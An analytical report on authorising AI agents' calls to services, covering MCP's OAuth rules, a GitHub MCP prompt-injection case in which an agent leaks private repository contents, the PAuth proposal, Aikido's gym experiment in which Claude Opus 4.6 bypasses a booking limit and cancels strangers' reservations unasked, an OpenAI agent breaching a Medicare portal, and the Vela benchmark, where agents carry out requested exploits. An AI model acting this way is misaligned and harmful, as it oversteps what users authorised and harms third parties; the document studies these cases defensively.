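Many agents use services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to call tools and services. The agent's software contains an MCP client, and the service owner or a third party runs an MCP server, which offers operations to the agent as tools. For example, a booking supplier could put an MCP server in front of its existing API so that any compatible agent could find and use its booking operation.

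The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project released the current version of its standard on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Its authorisation rules build on OAuth and set requirements for both the client and the server. The client must specify which MCP server it wants a token for, include the token in every request, and send each server only tokens issued by that server's authorisation server. It should also request only the permissions it needs. The MCP server must check that each token is valid and was issued for that server, and must reject expired tokens.

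The July version also requires a client to check which server issued an authorisation code before exchanging the code for a token. An agent may deal with dozens of authorisation servers, and without this check a malicious server could trick the client into sending it a code issued by an honest one. The check works only if the honest server includes its identity in the response, which the standard recommends but does not yet require.

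**MCP forbids passing tokens through.** An MCP server often has to call another service to do its job. It must get a separate token for that service rather than forward the one it received from the agent. If a calendar service and the gym both accept any genuine token, someone who steals a token from the calendar service can use it at the gym, although the member never allowed that. If the gym's MCP server forwards tokens to the supplier's API, the API's logs may also show the calls as coming from the wrong software, which makes it harder to investigate what went wrong. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding can bypass controls such as rate limits.

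The same guide describes a confused deputy problem that can arise during consent. An MCP server may connect many clients to another company's API under a single identity. Once a user has agreed to this, the other company may leave a cookie in her browser and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can register his own client and send her a link. If she clicks it, the company skips the consent screen because of the cookie, and the attacker receives a code that he can exchange for access to her account. Such MCP servers must therefore get the user's consent for each client separately.

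The July version also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, now gives the agent an identifier to send back with later requests. If the server doesn't check whose cart it is, anyone who obtains the identifier can change the contents. This is another case of a missing authorisation check. The guide tells servers to store each identifier together with the user it belongs to. It also lists treating a token's scopes as sufficient, without further checks on the server, as a common mistake.

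MCP's permissions can still be broader than the task. If the server gives no guidance about scopes, the client falls back to requesting every scope the server lists. The project defends this by arguing that a general-purpose client knows too little about each service to choose, and that the user can still decide on the consent screen. When an operation needs a further permission, the client should request it along with all its earlier ones, so that it keeps them. This is convenient, but it means that an agent that books a class on Monday, cancels one on Tuesday and updates an address on Wednesday may hold a token on Thursday that allows all three, even if it no longer needs them.

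Low adoption is another weakness. Hyrax (2026) cites a survey by the security firm Astrix, from before the July release, in which only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth. This suggests that few MCP servers could receive the kind of limited token described above. It doesn't support Hyrax's conclusion that most deployments did not comply with the standard, because the official rules make authorisation optional and tell servers that run on the user's own computer to get their credentials another way.

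### The GitHub MCP case

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), by the Swiss security company Invariant Labs, shows how an agent could misuse permissions that its user really had. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, provides an MCP server that lets agents use its API. In the demonstration, the attacker posts a malicious issue. Issues on GitHub are bug reports or requests that other users can submit to a project.

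In the demonstration, a user had a public repository (a store of code and documents) and a private one. The user asked the agent to look at the issues in the public repository. The agent followed the instructions in the malicious issue, reading the private repository and publishing some of its contents in the public one.

GitHub was right to accept every request in the attack. The user was allowed to read the private repository and write to the public one. The agent could do both because it worked through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The attack did not rely on any bug in the MCP server. Each request would have passed an ownership check and a check of the token's audience and scope.

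With a token that covered only the public repository, the agent could not have read anything private. But a programmer may well want one agent to work on both repositories, and would then grant access to both. The agent was permitted both to read and to post, and the harm came from combining the two. Zhou and Zhang note more generally that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it anywhere, which ordinary read and write scopes do not express.

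In DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers said developers could avoid the problem by checking each of the agent's actions, but suspected that many chose to "always allow" them.

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning agents' tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This blocks one way of stealing credentials, and GitHub was well placed to add it because all the calls pass through its server. But the scanner recognises secrets by their format, so it can't distinguish a confidential paragraph about an unreleased product from ordinary text.

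### Deriving the permissions from the task

If GitHub had known that the user only wanted the agent to look at issues, it could have refused to publish private material. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose a system, PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), that sends the user's own words to every service involved. Each service then works out which calls the task requires.

They argue that no set of scopes can do this, however fine-grained. A bank could offer a permission for transfers of up to $500, but a user who asks for a payment of $100 has not allowed one of $499. Some values are also unknown when the user gives consent. Their main example is a user who asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. The correct amount depends on the balance Citi reports later.

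PAuth handles the example in four steps.

1. The user signs the text of the task digitally, so that the agent can't change it, and the agent's side sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The bank never runs the program. Conventional software extracts from it the part that determines each call the bank expects, which the paper calls a "natural language slice".
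3. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns the figure in a signed "envelope", which also records how Citi produced it.
4. When the agent asks Chase for the transfer, it attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, works out the expected payment and compares it with the request.

Chase's slice would amount to this:

```
balance = Citi.getBalance(user)
require balance > 1000
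Chase.transfer(from: user's Chase account,
               to: user's Citi card,
               amount: balance / 4)
```

If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to the Citi card. If the agent requests $301, or tries to send the $300 to someone else, Chase asks the user whether to allow it. This works whether the agent misread the task or followed a malicious web page, because Chase does not rely on the agent's description of what the user wanted.

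### How well PAuth performed

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench, a set of 100 user tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel, office work and shopping. They extended AgentDojo, an existing test of agents' resistance to prompt injection, and added the shopping tasks. For each task they replayed the correct sequence of calls and then made calls that departed from it, 634 in all. Some changed the recipient or amount of a payment, some used a tool the task did not need, and others were meant to skip a condition such as a spending limit.

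PAuth blocked all 634, meaning it would have asked the user before going ahead. With the original wording, it let 71 of the 100 tasks run without asking the user. The other 29 left something out or referred the agent to another source. For example, one asked the agent to invite a new colleague to a chat service and add her to "the necessary channels". The complete version gave her name, email address and the two channels. When the wording was complete, PAuth let all 100 tasks run without a question.

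The results were the same in AgentDojo and in a separate set-up with OpenClaw, the software that Bird used. Each service has to pay for its own translation, which cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model.

These are good results for the checking mechanism, since a service with a correct slice can use exact comparison to catch a wrong amount or recipient, however the agent arrived at it. The test gives less support to the translation step, which everything else depends on. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found them correct, but most of the tasks were unambiguous, and the complete versions had been written that way deliberately.

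Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would almost always block a legitimate call, because a wrong rule would allow an unwanted call only if the two matched by chance. This is convincing for a wrong account number but less so for a missing condition. If Chase's model left out the words "if the balance is over $1,000", the rule would not need a chance match to allow a payment of $225 from a balance of $900.

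The 29 incomplete tasks also matter because people often leave things out when they ask for help, as Bird did when he asked about the waitlist. PAuth would probably have helped him, because nothing in his words implied cancelling another member's reservation, and the server would have asked him whether he wanted to do that. But PAuth treats ambiguous requests as a separate problem, for the agent to settle with its user beforehand.

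PAuth does not replace the ownership check. If a user signs a task that tells the agent to cancel a stranger's place, the cancellation is what the task requires. Sharma and colleagues say that services must still provide their own security controls, including ones that stop an agent from replaying an approved call in another session.

Deriving permissions from a task also reduces the user's privacy, because the service has to read the task. If a gym member asks her agent to book pilates on Thursday and send the time to her physiotherapist, the gym would learn that she has a physiotherapist. The researchers accept this as unavoidable because the alternative is to trust the agent's account of what the task requires.

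### Comparison with the reviews' requirements

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably did all of this. An ordinary OAuth token can identify the person, but it limits the agent only to broad kinds of operation. PAuth sets much tighter limits. Its signed task and envelopes could also serve as evidence in a dispute, although AuthBench did not test this.

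Their review also explains why the problem is hard. A check close to the model can use the conversation and the task, but the agent may be able to avoid it. The agent can't easily avoid a check at the service, but the service often receives only a credential. PAuth therefore sends the task to the service. But Surapani and colleagues object that the task itself may be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request could lead to broader permissions than the user intended. PAuth addresses this by having the user read the task before signing it, which works only if users read carefully.

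They would also judge such systems by measures such as wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as the share of attacks blocked. AuthBench covers wrongful refusals. Its claim to reduce the burden on users rests on a count of calls. Of the 100 tasks, 44 need at least three calls, and a user would otherwise have to approve each one. The study involved no users, so it cannot show how often people would be asked a question or how carefully they would answer.

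Zhou and Zhang are more concerned with limits that are lost between systems. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the agent's system records this correctly. But the credential it issues only grants permission to send mail, so the mail service would let the agent write to anyone, even though it checks the credential properly. PAuth avoids that loss by having each service derive the limits from the original text, but a limit can then be lost when the service's model translates that text.

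### Who has to adopt what

All these designs need work on both sides, and they fail in different ways when only one side does it.

| Design | Service side | Agent side | If only one side adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token with narrow scope | Issues limited tokens and enforces the limits on every operation | Requests only what the task needs | An agent with the user's password bypasses the service's limits. An agent that wants a narrow token can't get one from a service that offers only full access. |
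| Token that identifies user and agent | Issues the token and records both identities | Identifies itself to the authorisation server | The service sees only the user, and can't tell her actions from the agent's. |
| MCP's rules on audience and forwarding | Rejects tokens meant for other services and forwards none | Specifies the server for which it wants a token | A careless server accepts tokens stolen elsewhere, however careful the client is. |
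| PAuth | Translates the task, checks calls and signs results | Sends the signed task and passes on the envelopes | Without a task, the service has to ask the user about each call. A service without PAuth allows whatever its ordinary permissions allow. |

Bird could hardly have limited his agent to booking if the gym's supplier offered only a full login. But even if the supplier built a careful system of limited tokens, it could still receive calls from agents whose users had shared their passwords. The supplier can make tokens easier to use than passwords, but it may be unable to tell an agent using a member's password from the member.

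PAuth also makes services depend on each other. If Chase adopts it and Citi does not, Citi will not sign the balance, so Chase cannot confirm that $300 is the right amount. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an organisation could run a trusted intermediary for websites that have not adopted PAuth. The intermediary would hold the OAuth tokens, check the agent's calls against the task and pass on only those that match. This requires no change to the website, but the user has to trust the intermediary, and the website gains no protection from agents that connect to it directly.

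## How do agents behave when a service fails to check?

If a service has neither an ownership check nor any way to learn what the user wanted, its other customers depend on the agent not to send the wrong request. How well that works may depend on whether the agent comes upon a flaw while doing an ordinary task for an honest user, or a malicious user who already knows of a flaw tells the agent to exploit it.

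Researchers need to measure separately how often an agent exploits a flaw that its honest user never asked it to exploit, and how often it refuses when a malicious user does ask. An agent could refuse every openly criminal request and still cancel a stranger's booking because that looked like the quickest way to get its user a place.

### Aikido's recreation of the gym case

On 25 August 2026 the security firm Aikido published an experiment in which nobody told the agent to attack anything. Aikido built a synthetic gym website with the two flaws from Bird's account: only the web page enforced the seven-day booking window, and the cancellation operation didn't check who owned the booking. It connected OpenClaw, running Claude Opus 4.6, to the site and held ten conversations with the agent. TechRepublic reported that these included 1,130 messages and tool calls in total.

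According to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026), Aikido ran the model with its ordinary safety training but without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering or acting.

The agent bypassed the booking window in nine of the ten runs, and in five of those nine it needed only the user's first message. In two runs it then cancelled another member's confirmed booking. Aikido said no prompt had asked the model to exploit a vulnerability.

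In one of those two runs, the cancellation automatically gave the free place to the first person on the waitlist. The model then wrote that it "shouldn't have tested that on a real reservation" and that one member had lost their spot. Bird's agent had apologised in much the same way. In both cases the model explained what was wrong with the call only after making it.

Ten runs are too few to give a precise rate. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 99.7% for getting round the booking window, and from 2.5% to 56% for cancelling someone else's booking. If the true cancellation rate were 56%, ten runs would produce two or fewer cancellations only about one time in forty.

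The intervals account for chance but not for how Aikido worded its prompts. All ten opening prompts directed the model to look at the site's API or backend, and several mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for consistent bookings. A user who writes this is hinting at an exploit without asking for one. The nine bypasses are therefore evidence of how the agent behaves when users point it at the API. The Hacker News notes that Aikido published no comparison runs with a plain booking request, so we can't tell from this test how often the agent would have found the flaw if a user had simply asked for a class.

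The hint explains the two cancellations less well, because the prompts drew attention to a limit on dates, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they drew attention to other members' bookings. But the eight runs without a cancellation were not necessarily all refusals, since in some of them the agent may never have tried cancelling, or may have had no reason to.

Aikido also examined 16 points at which the model chose its next step. On average, the most common choice had a probability of 96.38%, so the model's behaviour at any one point was fairly predictable. But if a conversation contained 16 independent choices with that probability, the model would make the most common choice every time in only about 55% of conversations.

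Oliver Smith, the Aikido researcher, offered two possible explanations. Safeguards may be too sensitive to explicit requests and not sensitive enough to indirect ones, or models may lose track of the ethical context over a long series of tool calls. The experiment can't show which is correct. An agent can make dozens of tool calls after a single message, so the five early bypasses don't necessarily count against the second explanation.

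Aikido has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security products. The page on its site that carries the article by Durnas invites readers to scan their apps for IDORs, the flaw behind the two cancellations. This is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the test, and The Hacker News links to a public repository for it. Aikido's researchers also disclosed a weakness that made the result look worse for the model, saying that more reasoning would probably have led to more refusals.

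The software has also changed. Aikido used the 1 April 2026 version of OpenClaw, which is close to what Bird would have had, and the project had released another 168 versions by 25 August.

### What Anthropic reported before the release

In February, Anthropic (2026) published a system card for Opus 4.6, a report on its tests of the model. According to The Hacker News, the card recorded an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings". TechRepublic explains that the model sometimes took risky actions without first asking permission, in both coding and computer use.

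Anthropic had therefore noticed the general tendency more than two months before Bird's agent acted on it. It concluded that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour was large enough to affect its assessment of whether to deploy the model. Anthropic was probably both being candid and choosing to accept a known risk. The disclosure would have been little use as a warning to someone booking a pilates class, because few such users read system cards, and the phrase "overly agentic" would not have told them that a stranger might lose a place in the class.

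The same card reports that Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of harmless requests in Anthropic's harder test, compared with 0.83% for Opus 4.5 and 8.50% for Sonnet 4.5. A model can refuse fewer harmless requests without accepting more harmful ones, so these figures don't show that Anthropic made Opus 4.6 too obliging.

A test of refusals may also miss the kind of mistake that Bird's agent made. Asking for a place in a class was a legitimate request, so the agent had no reason to refuse the whole thing. It should have continued the task but left out one step. To train and test for this behavior, a developer must look at what the model does in the middle of a task, as well as how it answers the opening message.

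### The Medicare portal

In a more serious case, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent seems to have been doing ordinary research. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), it was researching public spending on medicines during internal work at OpenAI. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, identifies the site as the Medicare Statistics Portal and reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

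*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites the breach as an example of the dangers of agents. Its source is a September Axios report by Bradley Olson. According to the report's headline, the agents breached the portal and attempted other hacks "in routine data collection". If that is right, the agents were not carrying out a hacking exercise.

Most of the other break-ins that companies disclosed in mid-2026 arose in security testing. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) traced the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to an OpenAI test of maximum cyber capability. In another case, according to The Hacker News, a misconfigured test environment left Anthropic's models with internet access, and they breached three real organisations. A model in a hacking test has been directed to hack, so its conduct is a poor guide to what an agent will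 do on an ordinary task.

The portal is not a clear example of a service that failed to check. Smalley and Greig (2026) write in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents penetrated cybersecurity protections. Those protections evidently had some weakness, since the agents got in, but an agent that overcomes a protection is harder to excuse than one whose request the server accepts without checking.

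Smalley and Greig report that the agents did not access individuals' medical records and that the Australian government did not learn of the breaches until almost three months later. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and acknowledged that it should have notified the government promptly. OpenAI may not have been solely at fault for what followed, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too.

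Responsibility on the agent's side is simpler to assign here than in the gym case, because OpenAI both developed the model and was using the agent itself. It can't argue that a careless customer gave the instructions. The case also shows that even a company that builds such models can lose control of one during internal research, so a gym member is unlikely to keep control just by wording her instructions carefully.

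### How the Vela benchmark tests a malicious user

In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang and Hu (2026) studied whether a service's known flaws become harder to exploit when a user who attacks it on purpose has to go through an agent. Having to go through an agent could make an attack harder because the tools that the service offers to agents may not include the operation the attacker needs, and the agent may refuse to help.

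Their benchmark, Vela, contains 44 documented vulnerabilities from twelve families of web applications. Some come from widely used software, including eleven from WordPress plugins, and others from training applications with deliberate flaws. In 18 cases, the attack needs exact control of an input, such as a database command hidden in a text field. In 15, the attack is a well-formed request that breaks a rule about ownership, roles or the order of steps, as in the gym case. The other 11 involve files or other protected resources.

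Yang and Hu attempted each attack in three ways, always with the same account and the same starting data:

1. **Direct access.** The attacker sends the request through the application's ordinary web interface.
2. **Scripted call.** A script attempts the attack through the tools that the service offers to agents.
3. **Agent.** The attacker tells an agent what to do, and the agent chooses its own calls to those tools.

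Direct access worked for all 44 flaws, because the researchers included only flaws they could reproduce that way. If the scripted call then failed, the tools had stopped the attack, and if it worked but the agent failed, the agent had stopped it. After each attempt, separate software checked whether the attack had worked, for example by looking at the application's data, because an agent can wrongly report success.

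The researchers built the tools from descriptions of normal use, without looking at the flaws, because knowing the flaws might have led them to close gaps that a real company would have overlooked. The tools took the user's identity from a trusted component, so an agent could not pretend to be another user. The tools added no authorisation checks to those the application already had.

The three agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, and xAI's Grok Build with Grok 4.7, all in their October 2026 versions. Each had five attempts at every attack request, and a flaw counted as still exploitable if even one attempt succeeded. The software approved the agents' tool calls automatically. This was reasonable because an agent normally asks its user for approval, and here the user was the attacker.

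### No attack failed because an agent refused

With Claude Code and the main set of tools, 40 of the 44 flaws (91%) remained exploitable. Attacks on the other four failed because the tools lacked a necessary operation or parameter. The agent prevented none of the attacks that the script could carry out.

The attacks most relevant to missing authorisation checks are those that break ownership, role or workflow rules, and 14 out of 15 of these still worked. The trusted component identified the calling account but did not establish that the record belonged to that account.

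Codex also carried out all 40 attacks, while Grok Build managed 38, so the agents differed by only two cases, or 4.5 percentage points. Grok Build failed those two because it sent malformed calls or gave up partway, not because it refused. Doubling its limits on time, text and tool calls let it complete one of them. It also completed only 76% of attempts at legitimate tasks, against 82% for Claude Code and 83% for Codex, so a service owner could hardly regard its failures as a safety feature.

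Steinberger said after the gym case that the latest models from the top laboratories would usually refuse. Vela is evidence against this, because it tested recent models and some of the requests openly stated the malicious outcome. But it doesn't quite refute him, because an agent could refuse four times out of five and still fail the case on the fifth attempt. The total therefore doesn't show occasional refusals.

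The result also fits poorly with half of Smith's first explanation, that safeguards react too strongly to explicit requests. If they did, some of Vela's attacks should have failed for that reason. The comparison is loose because Smith was writing about Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, while Yang and Hu used newer models in other software.

In one case, the agent supplied steps missing from the attacker's instructions. A training application called crAPI lets a customer get a refund without returning the goods. The attacker asked only for the final step, submitting the return, which produced no refund on its own. Claude Code first looked up the order and started a return, then submitted it, and the application credited the account. The attacker could have used every operation the agent used, but didn't need to know about the first two.

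Honest customers don't want to learn the steps of a returns procedure either, so a rule that stopped agents from filling in missing steps would make them much less useful. Yang and Hu conclude that the service should check its workflow rules against the current state of the application at every step. In this example, the service would confirm that the goods had come back before paying the refund.

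### The choice of tools made a larger difference

Yang and Hu also gave the same agent three different tool designs. One had a separate tool for each documented operation, with its original parameters. The main design had a tool for each common workflow, such as placing an order, with a limited set of parameters. The last had a single tool that accepted requests in ordinary language, and a language model on the service's side turned each request into an operation.

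| Tools offered to Claude Code | Flaws still exploitable | Legitimate workflows supported | Attempts at legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each operation | 42 of 44 (95%) | 46 of 50 (92%) | 89% |
| One for each workflow | 40 of 44 (91%) | 42 of 50 (84%) | 82% |
| One for requests in ordinary language | 17 of 44 (39%) | 23 of 50 (46%) | 41% |

The ordinary-language tool blocked far more attacks than the tools for individual operations, but much of its apparent safety came from supporting only half as many legitimate workflows. Similarly, a gym could prevent every improper cancellation by removing cancellation from its tools, but members would then have to cancel by phone.

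Some of the protection did not depend on losing legitimate workflows. All three designs supported 21 of the legitimate workflows, which corresponded to 17 of the flaws. Attackers could exploit 16 of those 17 flaws through the tools for individual operations, 15 through the workflow tools and 9 through the ordinary-language tool. Of the eight attacks that failed through the ordinary-language tool, six failed because the service found the right operation but did not pass on the value that the attack depended on. In the other two cases, Claude Code failed to carry out the attack.

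The service's language model had to fit each value into a field with a declared type and range, and it dropped any text that did not fit. This acted as input validation on the service's side. It could remove a malicious command from a date field but would let a stranger's reservation number through.

A better design for the gym would leave out the reservation number. Its tool could accept a class and a date, then look up the caller's own reservation for that class. An agent could not then specify anyone else's reservation. Yang and Hu similarly advise services to tie such parameters to the user's identity and to remove control over inputs that a task doesn't need.

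Even then, the gym would have protected only one way into its system. All 44 flaws in Vela worked through the ordinary web interface, and restricting the agents' tools did not change that. Bird's agent found the gym's API on its own, so it could have ignored such tools.

### Limits of the benchmark

The researchers chose the vulnerabilities and built the tools themselves, so Vela's 91% doesn't estimate how many flaws on the web an agent could exploit. A company that offers fewer operations might block more attacks. The researchers also changed only one thing at a time, so a different agent might do better or worse than Claude Code with the ordinary-language tool.

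Vela does not test whether agents can discover unknown flaws. Its attacker already knows the flaw and supplies what the attack needs, while the agents in the gym and in Aikido's experiment found the flaws during their work. Vela also excludes agents that operate a website through a browser, and attacks in which a stranger's text misleads an honest user's agent.

Vela also didn't test two measures that might have led to more refusals. An employer might write stricter instructions for its staff's agents, or require a supervisor to approve certain calls. In Vela, the agents kept their makers' standard instructions, with no added warning about security, and only the attacker could approve their actions.

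### How much more careful agents would help

If a future agent refuses a malicious request nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 22 times has a 90% chance. The attacker can also switch to another agent or write a script. Vela's rule of counting one success in five therefore suits an opponent who can keep trying, though it may seem harsh on the agents.

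Honest users, unlike attackers, aren't trying to get past an agent's restraint. Developers can therefore prevent real harm by making agents more careful, even if this does little to stop attackers. If agents now cancel a stranger's booking in 20% of conversations like Aikido's, and better training reduces that to 2%, nine in ten members who would have lost their place will keep it. The 20% is very uncertain, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figure.

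A service owner would still be unwise to leave out a check because agents are improving. The owner doesn't choose which agent its customers use, or which model and version it runs on. OpenClaw had 168 releases between April and late August, more than one a day, and no gym or booking supplier could test how each one behaves.

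## Should an agent judge whether a parameter is legitimate?

Better training can make an agent more careful, but its developer still has to decide what it should be careful about. Suppose a gym member's agent is about to send the server a request to cancel reservation 48213.

The agent can check that 48213 has the form of a reservation number and trace where the number came from. It can also try to judge parameter legitimacy, meaning whether the member is entitled to have this number used in this request. An agent has much better evidence for the first two than for legitimacy.

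### The evidence for each judgement

The agent can check the form of a value against the API's specification. If the field takes a whole number, 48213 is valid but "my Thursday class" is not. A mistake here does little harm, because the server should reject a malformed value anyway.

The agent also has fair evidence of where the number came from. The user may have typed it, or the agent may have fetched it from the list of her reservations. It may have appeared in something else the agent read, such as an email or a waitlist. The model may also have made it up, as language models sometimes do with numbers. The software around the model can record which call returned each value, and that is safer than relying on the model's memory.

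Judging provenance means asking whether this source should supply this value for this purpose, because a source can be reliable on one point and have no authority on another. The gym's API is the best source for the reservation number of Thursday's class, but it doesn't show whether the member wants to cancel. A stranger's email may contain the correct reservation number and still give the agent no reason to use it.

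The agent has much less evidence of entitlement. The supplier's database records who holds reservation 48213, but the agent sees only indirect signs of that record. If the number appears in the member's own list, she almost certainly may cancel it. Otherwise, the reservation may be her son's, she may be a receptionist, or it may belong to a stranger. The agent can also consider what she says and what the gym's published rules allow, but neither establishes who holds the reservation.

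An agent can know where a reservation number came from without knowing whose it is. The user may type in a stranger's number, or the agent may find her own number in an email. Tracing where a parameter came from is a good defence against prompt injection, but no report suggests that anyone misled Bird's agent. It had found a real reservation number in the course of its work and used it on its own initiative.

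### Reasons to leave entitlement to the service

The server can look up whether a user is entitled to cancel a reservation, while an agent that judges this itself is guessing. But the agent doesn't always need the server's record to notice a problem. If reservation 48213 isn't on its own user's list, the agent should find out more before cancelling anything.

If developers instead gave agents a strict rule never to touch a reservation outside the user's own list, a receptionist's agent could do almost none of its work, and a mother's agent could not cancel her son's swimming lesson. The rule would most hinder people who look after others. An agent can make the rule less restrictive by asking the user instead of refusing, and an employer can state once, in the agent's standing instructions, that it works at the front desk. Such instructions help receptionists more than families, since few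 parents will write them. But if an agent asks too often, users may start to approve everything without reading it.

A model's judgments may also vary. In Aikido's test, the same model cancelled another member's booking in some conversations and not in others. Those results show the model's actions rather than its considered judgments, but they give little reason to expect those judgments to be consistent. Users can also manipulate the model, for example by claiming that the stranger whose place they want is their husband.

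Users who lie to their agents are mainly a problem for the server, which has to withstand them whatever agents do. A liar could defeat an agent's judgement, but that judgement can still be useful when an honest user gives the agent a true account to work from. This argument is weaker when a third party does the lying. An email that reads "your reservation 48213 has a fault and needs cancelling" gives the agent both a number and a false reason to use it. Checking where the instruction came from is a better defence in that case, because a rule against acting on instructions in a stranger's email doesn't depend on how convincing the email is.

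Owners might also neglect their own checks. If agents stopped most improper requests, an owner would receive few complaints and might never add the missing check. Some owners have already relied on checks in their web pages in this way. The security writer Bruce Schneier responded to the gym case by calling for better defence, because he expects AIs to find and exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist (*AI Genie in the Wild*, 2026).

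If agents exploit flaws to teach suppliers about them, strangers are harmed. An agent that stops and reports the flaw gives the supplier the same information without that harm. Some owners will be slow to learn either way. A commenter on Schneier's post described a family friend with no software background who is building his own website to manage rentals of his holiday home. Someone like him may never have heard of an ownership check, and his guests would benefit from careful agents until he learns about it.

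A further objection is that an agent acts for its user and, like a browser, should not be expected to check whether that user may submit a form. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that people who are entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to do so through an agent. On their account, the agent claims no entitlement of its own and resembles the browser the user chose.

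Services also write rules for their own benefit. Pattison and colleagues list locking in users' data and protecting a competitive position among the plausibly illegitimate reasons for restricting agents. An agent that enforced every rule it read would protect the service's interests against those of the person who installed the agent.

This is a good argument against agents that obey every rule, but it doesn't justify cancelling a stranger's place, because the principle covers only what the user is already entitled to do. Pattison and colleagues add that the agent must stay within what the user has authorised and within the limits that bind the user. They also accept that a service may restrict agents to protect other people's privacy or prevent conduct that would be unlawful if the user did it.

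An agent should therefore consider whom a rule protects. The rule that members may cancel only their own places protects other members, so an agent has a strong reason to respect it. A rule against comparing the gym's prices with a rival's would protect only the gym. The seven-day booking window is harder to classify. It gives everyone the same chance at a popular class, but the gym may have introduced it only because it plans its staffing a week at a time.

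### Reasons for the agent to judge it anyway

When a program is unsure whether it may do something, it can often send the request and let the server decide, because a refusal does no harm. An agent can't rely on this approach when it has reason to believe that the server will not refuse.

Bird's agent seems to have been in that position. In the message quoted by Willison (2026), it reported "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". If it had concluded this before it sent the call, it had evidence that only its own restraint protected the people on the waitlist. But the order of events is unclear. The agent also reported a test on the person in first place and added that "it actually went through". This suggests that it confirmed the flaw by making the call, and may only have suspected it beforehand.

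One objection is that a missing check is evidence about the server, not the user. A small club might deliberately let any member edit the roster because its members trust each other and nobody wants to be the administrator. An agent that treated every open operation as a flaw would be a nuisance there. But if the agent can't tell a trusting club from a careless supplier, it can ask its user, who probably knows which one she is dealing with.

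Another reason for the agent to use judgement is that the member who lost a place had no say in what happened. The usual answer is that the gym should protect its members and the agent should serve its user. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, gives this answer some support. Pattison and colleagues take from it the duties of loyalty, care and obedience, which a delegate owes to the person who appointed them and not to strangers.

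That division of labour works only if the gym checks ownership. Without that check, only restraint on the agent's side protects a stranger on the waitlist. Loyalty to Bird did not require the cancellation either, since he asked the agent to undo it as soon as he heard about it.

The comparison with a human assistant is also persuasive. Suppose a secretary phones the gym to ask whether her employer can move up the waitlist, and the receptionist offers to remove any name she reads out. Most people would expect her to decline. She wouldn't need to see an ownership record to know that the names belonged to other people. Pattison and colleagues note that agency law sets duties and also defines when a delegate exceeds what the principal authorised.

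But a secretary may know the people at the gym, would be embarrassed if they found out, and could lose her job. A model has no comparable stake. That is a good reason not to blame a model as one would blame a person, but not to design agents to a lower standard. A defect in a widely used model can affect the conduct of every agent that runs on it, whereas one secretary's bad judgement affects one office.

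### The cost of wrongly stopping people

An invented example illustrates how much harm a fairly accurate judge could do. Suppose agents are about to send 10,000 requests that involve another person's record, and 2% of them are illegitimate. That makes 200 illegitimate requests and 9,800 legitimate ones, such as those from receptionists and parents. Suppose also that the agents judge both kinds correctly 95% of the time.

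The agents stop 190 of the 200 improper requests (95%), but they also wrongly stop 490 of the 9,800 proper ones (5%). So 72% of their 680 stops are mistakes, because proper requests are so much more common.

| Who decides | Improper requests stopped | Improper requests missed | Proper requests wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that are right 95% of the time | 190 | 10 | 490 |
| Agents that are right 99% of the time | 198 | 2 | 98 |
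| The server, from correct ownership records | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The server's lookup returns the same result however the caller explains the request, but that result can be wrong if the records are wrong. For example, if a gym has never recorded that a father manages his daughter's bookings, its server will refuse his request. Staff can fix this for all later requests by correcting the record once, which is a simpler repair than any available for a model's mistakes.

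Despite these numbers, it may still be worth letting agents judge. Even at 95% accuracy, they do more good than harm if losing a place to a stranger's agent is more than about 2.6 times as bad as having a proper request blocked (490 divided by 190). The ratio needed would be lower if agents stopped only to ask the user to confirm, because a question is much less annoying than a refusal.

The agents' judgement looks less useful once some services make their own checks. If nine in ten of these requests go to such services, and the improper ones are spread evenly, those services would have refused 171 of the 190 improper requests anyway. The agents' judgement would then prevent only 19 improper actions while still wrongly stopping 490 proper ones, or about 26 for each improper action prevented.

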